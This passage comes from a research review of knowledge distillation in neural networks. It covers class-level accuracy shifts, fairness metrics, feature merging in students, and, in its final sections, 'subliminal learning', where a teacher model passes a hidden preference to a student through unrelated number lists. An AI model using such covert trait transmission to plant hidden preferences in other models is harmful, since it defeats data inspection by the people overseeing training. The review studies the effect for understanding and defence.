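The paper's headline claim is that distillation significantly affects as many as 41% of classes. That figure matches the 408 in the last column, although other entries are higher. At low temperatures, the student's strengths and weaknesses resemble those of a small model trained alone. As the temperature rises to 20, they come to resemble the teacher's. At 40, the teacher's probabilities are so nearly uniform that they carry little information, and the student becomes more like a small model trained alone again.

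At T = 2, TinyViT differed from its teacher on 397 classes but from the small model trained alone on only 83, so the gap with the teacher looks mostly like an effect of size. "Size" here includes design, since TinyViT is not simply a narrower ViT-Base. An audit of the teacher alone would have been a poor guide to this student's weak classes at T = 2, and a much better one at T = 10.

If distillation changed nothing, a threshold of 0.05 would still flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance, and Mohammadshahi and Ioannou mention no correction for this. Counts of 300 or 400 are far too high to be due to chance, but counts of 69 or 78 are not much above 50. The classes were also tested on the same five networks, so the results are not independent and the number of false alarms could vary widely. The same caution applies to the 58 and 68 classes flagged at the mildest settings in the 2019 study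 by Hooker and colleagues.

On smaller datasets, chance could account for all the significant results. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the paper reports one significantly affected class at several temperatures. Across both datasets, all temperatures from 2 to 10 and both comparisons, 17 of 360 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about 18.

A standard remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the results up to that rank. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to about 5%.

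### Fairness and temperature

A change in accuracy on one class of object doesn't obviously bear on fairness, so Mohammadshahi and Ioannou also used datasets with labelled groups. The demographic parity difference (DPD) is the gap between the highest and lowest rates of positive answers across groups. The equalized odds difference (EOD), which also takes the correct answers into account, is the larger of the gaps between groups in true positive rate and in false positive rate.

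Suppose a classifier looks for smiles in 100 photographs of women and 100 of men.

| Group | Smiling | Smiles found | Not smiling | False positives | All positive answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 60 | 48 (80%) | 40 | 4 (10%) | 52 |
| Men | 40 | 36 (90%) | 60 | 6 (10%) | 42 |

The DPD is 52% − 42%, or 10 points. The EOD is also 10 points, because the classifier finds 80% of women's smiles and 90% of men's, while the false-positive rates are equal. A perfect classifier would have an EOD of 0, but its DPD would be worse than this one's, at 20 points, because more of the women are smiling.

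The fairness experiments used three datasets. In CelebA, the task was to detect smiles, and the groups were young and older people. Trifeature contains artificial images of ten shapes in ten colours and ten textures. The task was to name the shape, and the groups were the colours. HateXplain contains social media posts, and the task was to detect toxic ones. The posts were grouped by whether they mentioned gender or by whether they mentioned race. Scores are in percentage points, and lower scores are fairer.

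| Dataset and groups | Measure | Teacher | Student trained alone | Distilled, T = 1 | Distilled, T = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, age | EOD | 4.69 | 6.11 | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| CelebA, age | DPD | 9.41 | 10.60 | 9.97 | 9.01 |
| Trifeature, colour | EOD | 0.00 | 2.81 | 1.67 | 1.08 |
| Trifeature, colour | DPD | 3.64 | 4.12 | 3.75 | 3.22 |
| HateXplain, gender | EOD | 1.63 | 4.79 | 4.35 | 1.28 |
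| HateXplain, gender | DPD | 1.10 | 2.87 | 2.74 | 0.76 |
| HateXplain, race | EOD | 1.13 | 6.41 | 6.18 | 2.99 |
| HateXplain, race | DPD | 1.64 | 3.16 | 3.02 | 1.16 |

Distilled students were fairer than students trained without a teacher, and raising the distillation temperature mostly made them fairer still. The benefit faded at extreme temperatures, and by T = 40 the CelebA student's EOD was back to 6.05.

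The evidence that a student can be fairer than its teacher is weaker. At T = 9, the students had a lower DPD in every case but a lower EOD only for gender in HateXplain. The Trifeature teacher never made a mistake, so its DPD of 3.64 came from differences in how often each shape appeared in each colour. The student could get a lower DPD only by naming some shapes wrongly.

Higher temperatures may not always help. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) studies classifiers trained to withstand deliberately misleading inputs. It proves that, if the teacher's predictions are correct, raising its temperature on hard classes widens the student's gap in errors between classes. A method in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead raises the temperature on hate-speech examples to reduce a biased teacher's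 influence. The two recommendations are compatible if hard cases should get more weight when the teacher gets them right and less when it gets them wrong.

Distillation does not always improve fairness either. In *Fairness Implications of GNN-to-MLP Knowledge Distillation*, Capetz, Sun and Subramonian found that fairness generally got worse when they distilled networks designed for graph data into ordinary ones. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites a study of speech models in which distillation increased gender bias and reduced age bias.

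### Larger and newer models

The closest recent counterpart on larger models is *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026), which tested OpenAI's Whisper speech recognition models, with up to 1.55 billion parameters, and three distilled students. It divided the word error rate of the worst-served group by that of the best-served group. This ratio was lower for the student than for its teacher in 21 of 27 combinations of model pair, numerical precision and dataset. Four of the six exceptions came from the same model pair and concerned differences between ethnic groups.

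The students' overall error rates rose in all 27 settings, and a lower ratio does not necessarily mean a smaller gap. If one error rate rises from 20% to 23% and another from 10% to 12%, the ratio between them falls from 2.0 to 1.9, but the gap grows from 10 points to 11. The study also had no matching small models trained without a teacher.

Pruning affected speaker groups far less evenly. Removing half the weights of the largest Whisper model raised the error rate by 7.9 points for Black speakers and 0.4 points for Asian speakers. Ginjala and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to these group comparisons.

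Recent work on large language models covers pruning and quantization but not distillation. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, compressed three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. On one test of factual recall, the models lost a larger share of their correct answers about well-known subjects than about obscure ones, so compression does not always harm rare cases most. After one kind of quantization, the overall bias score stayed almost unchanged because the preference for stereotyped answers rose by about 6 points for men and fell by about 4 for women.

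### From uneven accuracy to merged concepts

A student may do worse on a class because it has lost the details that identify that class, or because it has merged the class with another. The two causes could lower accuracy by the same amount, but they should lead to different mistakes. A student that can no longer recognize cats might call them dogs, frogs or deer. One that has merged cats and dogs would mix up those two in both directions but still tell both from frogs.

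Mohammadshahi and Ioannou counted the disagreements between student and teacher for each pair of classes in CIFAR-10. The small network trained alone disagreed with the teacher most noticeably over cats and dogs, and distillation reduced these disagreements. At least for this pair, distillation seems to have helped the student keep similar classes apart.

Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, measured something closer to entanglement. They trained networks to recognize 40 attributes in CelebA at once, then tried to predict the output for each attribute from the outputs for the other 39. As they pruned more weights, the share of variance they could predict rose from 0.31 to 0.36 on average, which they interpreted as greater entanglement. But the share would also rise if a pruned network became worse at detecting lipstick, for example, and inferred it from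 the other attributes instead. The measure needs only a model's outputs, so researchers could easily apply it to a teacher, its student and a small model trained alone.

Trifeature comes even closer to testing for merged concepts, because the experimenter chooses each image's shape, colour and texture. Unlike gender and occupation, shape and colour are uncorrelated here apart from small imbalances, so a model whose accuracy on shapes depends on colour has not simply learned a real association. The teacher's EOD was 0, so its outputs showed no such dependence for the student to inherit.

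If entanglement is measured by EOD, the size effect is 2.81 − 0 = 2.81 points and the teacher effect at T = 9 is 1.08 − 2.81 = −1.73 points. This suggests that the smaller size made shape recognition depend on colour, and that imitating the teacher removed more than half of that dependence. The lower error rate cannot fully explain the improvement, because it fell by only 29% while the EOD fell by 62%.

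Even so, the student may be worse at recognising shapes in some colours, which would be a loss of ability rather than a merging of concepts. The EOD also compares the best and worst of ten colours, so it includes some chance variation. A stricter test would recolour the same image and check whether the student's answer changes to a particular wrong shape.

The experimenter could also make most circles red in the training images, because the theory of superposition predicts that correlated features merge first. On test images without this correlation, a student that had merged the two concepts would tend to label red squares as circles. If the teacher and a small model trained without the teacher made this mistake less often on the same images, that would point to distillation as the cause.

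## Looking inside teacher and student for merged features

To find out whether two concepts share a representation inside a student, researchers have to compare its activations with the teacher's. This is hard because they usually don't know which features the teacher has.

### A teacher whose neurons have known meanings

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, avoided this problem by building a teacher whose neurons are mostly easy to interpret. They trained this teacher, a small five-layer language model, on short children's stories. In a transformer, attention heads move information between tokens, and MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons) process each token separately. Each MLP block in this teacher has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can fire on any given token, so each neuron tends to specialize.

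As a check on how well this had worked, GPT-4o-mini described 100 neurons from example passages, then used only those descriptions to predict which new passages would activate them. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 67% when the neurons came from an ordinary model of the same width. Guessing would give 50%.

They then distilled the teacher's middle MLP block into a student block of 1,024 ordinary neurons, trained to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. The student's normalized squared error was 0.078, where 0 is a perfect copy. To trace each teacher neuron in the student, they averaged every student neuron's activation over the tokens on which the teacher neuron fired, then scaled the averages to add up to 1. About 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of each teacher neuron's total. In the reverse direction, about 150 teacher neurons accounted for 80% of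 each student neuron's total.

Student neuron 310 is a clear example, because the four teacher neurons that influence it most have nothing obvious in common. One responds to "own" and is linked to parts of the body, and another responds to "they" and is linked to verbs. A third responds to "together", and the fourth responds to "upon" and is linked to expressions of time.

Much of the contrast between 20 and 150 follows from the teacher having more neurons than the student. If each of the 8,192 teacher neurons is linked to 20 student neurons, each of the 1,024 student neurons must have 160 links on average. The 20 is also hard to interpret, because even an exact copy of the teacher would not score 1. Eight teacher neurons fire on each token, so if all eight were equally strong, a neuron's own copy would account for only an eighth of its total, and copies of the other active neurons would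 account for the rest.

Teacher neurons that often fire together tended to share student neurons. Korznikov and colleagues measured the distance between two teacher neurons' distributions over the student's neurons, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The average distance was 0.29 for pairs that fire together far more often than chance and 0.44 for pairs that seldom fire together. The toy models of superposition also merged correlated features when they had very few dimensions for the number of features.

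However, this distance can shrink without any merging. For example, a student might copy two teacher neurons exactly. If the two never fire together, the distance between them is 1. If half of each neuron's firings coincide with the other's, at equal strength, their distributions become (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67), and the distance falls to 0.33. A comparison with an exact copy of the teacher would show how much of the gap between 0.29 and 0.44 comes from the measure.

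The weights are further evidence of mixing. Korznikov and colleagues averaged the weights of the teacher neurons linked to each student neuron and compared the average with the student neuron's own weights. The cosine similarity was about 0.60, versus 0.15 after shuffling. Together with cases like neuron 310, this makes it likely that the student's neurons are polysemantic.

Polysemantic neurons can respond to several concepts and still keep them separable. Suppose a and b are the strengths of two concepts, and one neuron outputs a + b while another outputs a − b. The next layer can recover a from their sum and b from their difference. In this experiment, the student block's output was close to the teacher's, so on ordinary text the later layers would receive nearly the same information from either. Any new entanglement would have to come from the remaining error, or appear only when someone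 edits the activations.

The student is narrower than its teacher, and it also has no rule limiting how many neurons can fire. That rule seems to matter more than width. Among models trained without a teacher, dropping the rule at full width lowered the interpretability score from 0.866 to 0.667. Also cutting the neurons to 1,024 per block lowered it further to 0.605, a drop small enough to be chance. Testing a distilled student with 8,192 ordinary neurons would show how much of the mixing comes from compression. The experiment also covers only one block of one small model, and concepts in children's stories are mostly concrete.

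### The same experiment on a layer of Gemma

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept the type of neuron the same and varied only the width. Their teacher was one MLP block from Google's language model Gemma 3 4B. They trained four student blocks to reproduce its outputs, and counted a teacher neuron as matched if some student neuron had similar input and output weights (cosine similarity above 0.7 for both).

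The third column below assumes that each student neuron can match only one teacher neuron.

| Neurons in the student | Teacher neurons matched | Most that could be matched | Share of that maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6% | 100% | 73% |
| 5,120 | 28.2% | 50% | 56% |
| 2,560 | 6.3% | 25% | 25% |
| 1,280 | 0.9% | 12.5% | 7% |

Even the student as wide as its teacher failed to match more than a quarter of the teacher's neurons, so lack of space is not the only reason for a mismatch. Narrower students also copied much less than they had room for. Only about 7% of the narrowest student's neurons were copies, yet it left only 15% of the variance in the teacher's output unexplained, compared with 2% for the widest. The narrowest student must therefore have reproduced most of the output with neurons unlike the teacher's.

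The teacher neurons that had a match in the student tended to be the more active ones. A randomly chosen matched neuron has a higher average squared activation than a randomly chosen unmatched one 73% of the time for the widest student and 94% of the time for the narrowest. This fits the prediction that a network short of space prioritizes its most important features.

A teacher neuron without a match may still have an equivalent in the student that combines several neurons. To look for such equivalents, Shabalin and Piotrowski took the direction in which each teacher neuron writes its output. They measured how well the layer's output along that direction separated tokens on which the neuron was among the 32 most active from all other tokens. In the student with 2,560 neurons, about 7% of teacher neurons had no match but kept at least 70% of this separation, compared with about 9% that had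 a match by a looser standard.

One of the teacher's unmatched neurons, number 4300, fires on the opening bracket of an aside. The student has a neuron that fires on brackets before citations, but it pushes the output in the wrong direction. Most of the separation in the student comes instead from punctuation neurons, especially one that fires on em dashes. Since a dash can also introduce an aside, the student may have merged the two ways of introducing one. But the teacher had not kept brackets and dashes fully apart either, since neuron 4300 was among the 32 most active neurons on 87 of the 100 tokens that most strongly activated the dash neuron.

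### Removing one component at a time

Neither of those studies tested the effect of changing something inside the student. A researcher can do this with component ablation, which means disabling one part of a network, such as an attention head, and measuring how much performance falls.

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared three teachers with their students: GPT-2 with DistilGPT2, BERT with DistilBERT, and Llama 3.1 8B with Minitron 4B. Each student has half as many layers as its teacher. The main task was to continue a sequence of numbers scattered through filler text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". They measured performance as the logit of the correct next number minus the logit of the last number in the prompt. To disable a component, they replaced its output with its average output on scrambled prompts.

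The table shows how performance changed when they disabled the main heads in GPT-2 and DistilGPT2.

| What the head does | GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated elements | −27.83% | No such head found |
| Detects the numbers | −33.18% | −87.73% |
| Moves the numbers to the final token | −41.64% | −72.83% |
| Finds the number to increase by one | −34.94% | −77.57% |

These percentages exaggerate the gap between the models, because DistilGPT2 was worse at the task to begin with. Its logit difference was 3.75, compared with GPT-2's 6.11. Disabling the head that detects numbers lowered the logit difference by 3.29 in DistilGPT2 and 2.03 in GPT-2, so the student's drop was 1.6 times as large, rather than the 2.6 times calculated from the percentages. The effect on DistilGPT2 was still severe. Without that head, GPT-2 typically rated the correct number about 59 times as probable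 as the wrong one, while DistilGPT2 rated it only 1.6 times as probable.

The other pairs showed the same tendency. On average, disabling a component caused a loss 4.0 times as large in the student as in the teacher for the GPT-2 pair, 2.7 times for BERT and 2.6 times for Llama. A student with half the layers has about half the components, so dividing the work evenly would give a factor of about 2. The excess above 2 suggests that the students have fewer backup components.

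Haskins and Adams also found what looks like a merger. One MLP block in DistilGPT2 resembled two neighbouring blocks in GPT-2, with similarities of 0.634 and 0.687 when they compared the three directions along which each block's activations vary most. When they decoded the activations layer by layer, the correct number emerged at those two blocks in GPT-2 and at the single block in DistilGPT2. They concluded that the student had compressed a redundant calculation.

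The similarity scores alone could not have established this. Even if the two teacher blocks had done unrelated things in perpendicular directions, a student block that output their sum would have had a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, close to the observed values. The stronger evidence is that both teacher blocks help produce the same answer. Merging them joins two steps of one calculation rather than two concepts such as gender and occupation.

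Having fewer layers would probably also merge processing steps rather than features, because DistilGPT2's activation vectors are as wide as GPT-2's and so have as much room to keep features apart within a layer. The study didn't include equally small models trained without a teacher, so the effects may come from the students' size rather than from imitating a teacher.

Haskins and Adams propose an alignment score that measures how closely a student's components match its teacher's, in both activations and effect on performance. On the number task, the score was 0.95 for the GPT-2 pair and 0.98 for the Llama pair. But the score averages over all the teacher's components and lets several of them match the same student component, so a single merger would barely change it.

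*An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT* fine-tuned both models to predict people's occupations from short biographies, then disabled attention heads to see how the gap between men and women changed. In BERT, the gap for rare occupations with few men or few women depended heavily on which heads were disabled. It depended less on the choice of heads in DistilBERT, so the paper concluded that the student's bias was more evenly spread. DistilBERT was at least as fair as BERT for the occupations with the greatest gender imbalance.

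The researchers disabled the heads in one position in every layer at once, which removed 12 heads from BERT but only 6 from DistilBERT. This difference alone could have made the student's results vary less, so its bias may only appear to be evenly spread. The heads that mattered most also changed when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning. Even if the student's bias is evenly spread, disabling whole heads cannot show whether the heads hold gender and occupation in separate directions or in a merged one.

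### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns a single dictionary of features for two or more models. For models A and B reading the same token, it takes both activation vectors, h_A and h_B, and computes one list of feature strengths:

z = σ(W_A h_A + W_B h_B + b)

Here σ sets most of the strengths to zero. The crosscoder then rebuilds each model's activations from the same list, using a separate set of directions for each model:

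ĥ_A = D_A z and ĥ_B = D_B z

Each feature therefore has one strength but two directions, d_A and d_B. If only model B uses a feature, d_A will be close to zero. Researchers measure this with model B's share of the two directions' combined size, |d_B| / (|d_A| + |d_B|). A share near 0.5 indicates that both models have the feature, and a share near 1 indicates that only B does. The teacher and student can have different widths because each has its own directions.

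Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, trained crosscoders with 32,768 features on Qwen models before and after distillation from DeepSeek-R1. They tested models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The two versions shared most features, but some appeared only after distillation, including features for reconsidering an answer and for checking a calculation. Disabling reasoning features made words such as "wait" much less likely in the distilled model but had little effect on the original. Strengthening a self-correction feature lengthened one answer from 289 words to 970.

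This comparison shows what distillation added to an existing small model, but not what the student failed to keep apart, because it did not include the teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Some of the apparently new features may also be artefacts of the crosscoders' L1 penalty, which discourages large feature strengths. Later work has found that this penalty can make a feature that both models share look as if only one has it.

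Baek and Tegmark also tested how regularly the models arrange related words. If "man" is to "woman" as "king" is to "queen", the four activation vectors should form a parallelogram:

man − woman − king + queen = 0

The activations for "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" form a parallelogram when changing gender has the same effect on them whether or not the person is royal. At 1.5 billion parameters, the original model generally came closer to parallelograms than the distilled one. At 14 billion, the distilled model came closer for every type of word pair tested. Each distilled model is the same size as its original, so training must have caused the differences, although the direction of the effect seems to depend on size.

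A model can pass this test even if it has merged the two concepts. Suppose it stores only the sum of gender and royalty, with each equal to +1 or −1. The four words then have the values −2, 0, 0 and 2, and the expression above equals −2 − 0 − 0 + 2 = 0. The parallelogram is perfect, even though the model now represents two of the four words identically.

Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, did include the teacher. Their student was the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which they distilled again from three teachers. One teacher was the same size as the student, and the other two had 7 billion parameters and activation vectors more than twice as wide. For each teacher, they trained one crosscoder on the teacher and the student before and after this second distillation.

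A crosscoder computes one strength for each feature across all its models, so it does not directly show which model made the feature fire. Yu and colleagues solved this by keeping the teacher's input fixed and giving both student inputs the same activations, first from the student before distillation and then from the student afterwards. Any change in the features then had to come from the student.

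On-policy distillation barely altered the student's set of features. No feature appeared or disappeared, and in each of the three experiments, the firing rates of more than 98% of the frequently used features changed by less than 20%. The two larger teachers had 42 and 30 features that belonged mainly to them, and the student acquired none of these. Where training changed the student most, many of the largest changes were in features for words such as "wait" and "so", which mark a decision about how to continue. After distillation from the teacher of equal size, the "wait" feature fired 35% less often in the student, close to the teacher's 34%.

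These results suggest that on-policy distillation does little to rearrange a student's concepts. But this student was already small and distilled, so any merging could have happened earlier. One of the larger teachers also hardly changed the student's output probabilities, so the student's features had little opportunity to change.

Neither study measured the angle between two features' directions within each model, which is the crosscoder property that would best reveal a merger. If the directions for gender and occupation were perpendicular in the teacher and identical in the student, and all four directions had the same length, both features would have a share of 0.5. The crosscoder would then class them as common to both models, and only the angles would reveal the merger. Researchers could calculate these angles from crosscoders they have already trained and look for pairs of features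 whose directions are much closer together in the student than in the teacher.

### Students that use fewer features

Kang and Kim (2026), in *What Do Students Learn?*, found evidence that distillation makes a student's features more like its teacher's. They trained 20 large image classifiers (ResNet-152), 20 small ones without a teacher (ResNet-18), and 20 small ones by distillation, all on CIFAR-100. For each network, they took the top 50 principal components of the last hidden layer, which are the directions along which its activations vary most. They grouped components that behaved alike in different networks and treated each group as one feature.

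| Networks | Features active on an average image | Features shared with the teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | About 59 | |
| Distilled students | About 60 | 170 |
| Small networks trained alone | About 71 | 96 |

The study includes small networks trained alone, so it can separate the effect of size from the effect of imitation. Moving to the smaller design raised the number of active features by about 12, and adding a teacher lowered it by about 11. The students also shared more features with the teachers than with the small networks trained alone (132), even though those networks had the same design as the students. Kang and Kim concluded that the teacher's soft targets discourage features that are useful for only a few images.

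However, Kang and Kim counted a feature as active on an image if any of the 20 networks used it, so the counts do not measure how many features a single network uses. A count of 60, for example, could not come from one network, which has only 50 components. Students that resemble one another will have a lower combined count than networks that each learn a different solution, even if every individual network uses the same number of features.

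Principal components also cannot reveal superposition. They are perpendicular by definition, and a network cannot have more of them than it has dimensions, so they cannot represent overlapping features separately. They also don't correspond to concepts. Suppose a network stores gender and occupation along perpendicular directions, each with variance 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.6. Its principal components lie along their sum, with variance 1.6, and their difference, with variance 0.4. The larger component looks like a merged concept, although the network keeps the two apart. In a student that had merged them, only the sum would remain. An analysis that keeps only the 50 largest components could drop the difference from the first network too, and the two networks would then look the same.

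### Shifting one concept and measuring another

None of these studies included the most direct test of causal entanglement, which is to shift one concept inside the teacher and the student and measure how far a second concept moves in each.

For gender and occupation, a researcher would begin with sentences in which every occupation appears equally often with men and women. The average activation for sentences about women, minus the average for sentences about men, gives a gender direction. An occupation direction comes from the same sentences. The researcher then adds some of the gender direction to a middle layer and records two changes further on: how far the model's reading of gender moves, and how far its reading of occupation moves. Their ratio is the cross-effect:

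cross-effect of gender on occupation = change in occupation / change in gender

Dividing by the intended change matters because steering has less effect on some models, such as the larger of Kozlowski and Boutyline's two. The researcher then repeats the experiment in reverse, shifting occupation and measuring gender.

The invented results below are in log-odds, as read by probes in a later layer.

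| Model | Shift gender: change in gender | Shift gender: change in occupation | Cross-effect | Shift occupation: change in occupation | Shift occupation: change in gender | Cross-effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Student that knows less about gender | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Student that has merged the two | 4.0 | 2.4 | 0.60 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 0.60 |

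As in the pronoun test, lost information shrinks the intended change and a merger enlarges the unintended one. If the student retains so little information about gender that the intended change is close to zero, the ratio becomes meaningless, so the researcher should report both changes alongside the ratio.

At the edited layer, an occupation probe's output will change whenever the two directions overlap, even if the overlap has no effect on the rest of the network. The researcher should therefore probe a later layer and also record the model's final answer. If the answer changes but the probe's output does not, the student is combining two separate concepts after that layer.

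As with any measure of entanglement, the researcher needs the same scores for the teacher and for a small model trained without a teacher. The researcher also needs to add a random direction of the same length in each model as a control, since any large disturbance can change the output.

Yu and colleagues showed that edits of this general kind are possible in distilled models. They gave one student preliminary training on its teacher's answers, which raised its final accuracy on mathematics problems from 18.6% to 21.9%. Adding the resulting change in features to a student without this training raised its accuracy to 21.3%. When they applied the same changes to the wrong features, accuracy did not improve. But they measured only accuracy, so the edits could have affected other concepts undetected.

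The Sparse Transformer would suit a trial run because each neuron in the teacher block has a known input direction and output direction. A researcher could push the input towards one neuron's input direction and measure how much the block's output changes along that neuron's output direction and along another neuron's. The student block takes the same inputs and produces the same kind of output, so the researcher could run the same test on both blocks without first matching their features. A larger change along the other neuron's output direction in the student than in the teacher would be evidence of causal entanglement in at least that block.

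### How a sparse autoencoder can fake a merger

Researchers often use SAE features as the directions to shift a model along. This is risky because an SAE can join two concepts that the model keeps apart. SAEs are trained to use few features at a time, so if "female" and "nurse" often occur together, an SAE can learn one direction for "female nurse" instead of two separate ones. Shifting the model along that direction changes gender and occupation equally, even if the model stores them along perpendicular directions.

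Researchers commonly choose the size of an SAE's dictionary as a multiple of the model's width, so a narrower student would get a smaller dictionary than its teacher. With fewer features available, the student's SAE is more likely to combine concepts, which could easily look like an effect of distillation. Giving both SAEs the same number of features, and letting the same number be active at once, would remove this difference.

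An SAE may also miss the model's real features. Korznikov and colleagues could test this because they knew the true neurons in their teacher. They trained an SAE with the right number of features and the right number active at once. The cosine similarity between a neuron's true output direction and the nearest SAE direction averaged only 0.465. If someone steered the model along such an SAE direction, most of the change would be in directions other than the intended neuron's. A transcoder, which predicts a block's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself, did better, averaging 0.709.

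Dictionaries also vary from one training run to the next. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same Gemma layer, changing only the random seed. About 30% of features had a close match in the other transcoder when the dictionaries had about 32,000 features, but only about 2% did when they had a million. So if a feature in the teacher's dictionary has no counterpart in the student's, the student may still have the concept. The number of active features can also be unreliable. In Sarkar and Deka's SAEs for three layers of Pythia-410M, about 7,400 features were active at a time in one layer, but only about 250 in the other two.

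Probes can have this problem too. Mueller and colleagues varied the correlation between two concepts in the sentences they used to train probes and SAEs. Probes identified the concepts reliably up to a correlation of about 0.5 and less reliably above that, so the sentences in a cross-effect test should pair every occupation equally often with men and women.

A researcher can estimate the rate of false mergers by training two SAEs on the same teacher with different seeds and comparing them as if one came from a student. Any merger found this way must come from the method. A merger in the real student is more credible if it is larger than these false ones and if directions calculated from balanced sentences, without an SAE, produce the same cross-effect.

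## Telling new entanglements from ones the teacher passed on

When a test finds an entanglement in a student but not in its teacher, the teacher may have it too, but too faintly for the test to detect. Suppose that, in the pronoun test, changing the job from nurse to engineer raises the log-odds of "he" by 1.0 in both models, so they are equally entangled. But the teacher responds much more strongly to the person's stated gender.

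| Model (invented) | Effect of stated gender | Effect of job | Wrong pronoun for a male nurse | Wrong pronoun for a male engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 8.0 | 1.0 | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Student | 3.0 | 1.0 | 26.9% | 11.9% |

In 100 sentences of each kind, the teacher would get about 3 and 1 pronouns wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. The student would get about 27 and 12 wrong, a difference much harder to explain by chance. The entanglement would look new, although the student has only lost some knowledge about gender. Comparing log-odds instead of error counts avoids this mistake.

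A teacher can also contain an entanglement that never affects its outputs, as in the hypothetical Network B. If a student reproduced that network but lost the second copy of the gender feature, its nurse score would be o + 0.5g, so gender would affect its outputs for the first time. Only an edit inside the teacher could have revealed the entanglement beforehand.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

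Reading a student's training data may not reveal what its teacher passed on. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025, and published in *Nature* in 2026, that a teacher can transmit a preference through unrelated data. They called this effect subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The teacher receives a system prompt (a standing instruction) telling it that it loves a certain animal, and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers keep only the outputs that consist entirely of numbers and separators. They fine-tune a student on these, without the system prompt, and ask it to name its favourite animal. In the original study, students of an owl-loving teacher named owls over 60% of the time, compared with a baseline of about 12%, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’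 Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this, which Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate in symbols. Teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's training then changes its weights by Δ. The matrix J describes how the outputs that the student will imitate respond to each weight. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by JΔ. One gradient step to reduce this gap, with learning rate η, changes the student's weights by

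δ = η JᵀJΔ

The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is therefore

Δᵀδ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student's first step never moves it away from the teacher, and moves it towards the teacher whenever Δ affects the imitated outputs at all. If Δ was a small gradient step that increased the teacher's preference for owls, the student's step cannot reduce the student's preference for them, whatever inputs it trains on.

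A network with two weights shows why the shared start matters. Suppose that raising the first weight by 1 increases the network's preference for owls by 1, raising the second by 1 increases it by 2, and raising either by 1 increases its number output by 1. Training the teacher to prefer owls moves its weights by (1, 2), which raises its number output by 3. To match that output, a student with the same starting weights moves them in proportion to (3, 3), and its preference for owls rises in proportion to 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 9. In a student with different starting weights, raising each weight by 1 might instead change the preference by 1 and −2. Its preference would then change in proportion to 3 × 1 − 3 × 2 = −3, so imitating the teacher would reduce it. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that the guarantee depends on shared starting weights in a small classifier.

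Zhang and Chen point out that the theorem covers only the first training step. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested many steps in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their teacher learned to classify digits with ten of its outputs, while three spare outputs received no training. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It then classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55%. Its training steps pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component, accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing, although the student still matched the spare outputs as well as before.

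Subliminal learning mostly fails when teacher and student come from different base models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a single direction added to the model's activations. Adding such a direction to a model usually made it better at predicting the number lists it had written under that prompt. But adding OLMo's own direction to OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists. They concluded that the numbers carry side effects of the direction that are specific to one model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites exceptions in which traits passed between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of prompts.

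### Disagreement over what carries the trait

One proposed explanation is that subliminal learning itself results from entanglement. Zur, Loftus and colleagues noted in *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025) that a language model has far more tokens than dimensions, so some tokens' output directions must overlap. If "owl" overlaps with "087", a teacher that favors owls will write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to write "087" more often will also become more likely to write "owl". In support of this, they found that telling Qwen2.5-7B to love the number 23 raised its preference for cats from 1% to 90%.

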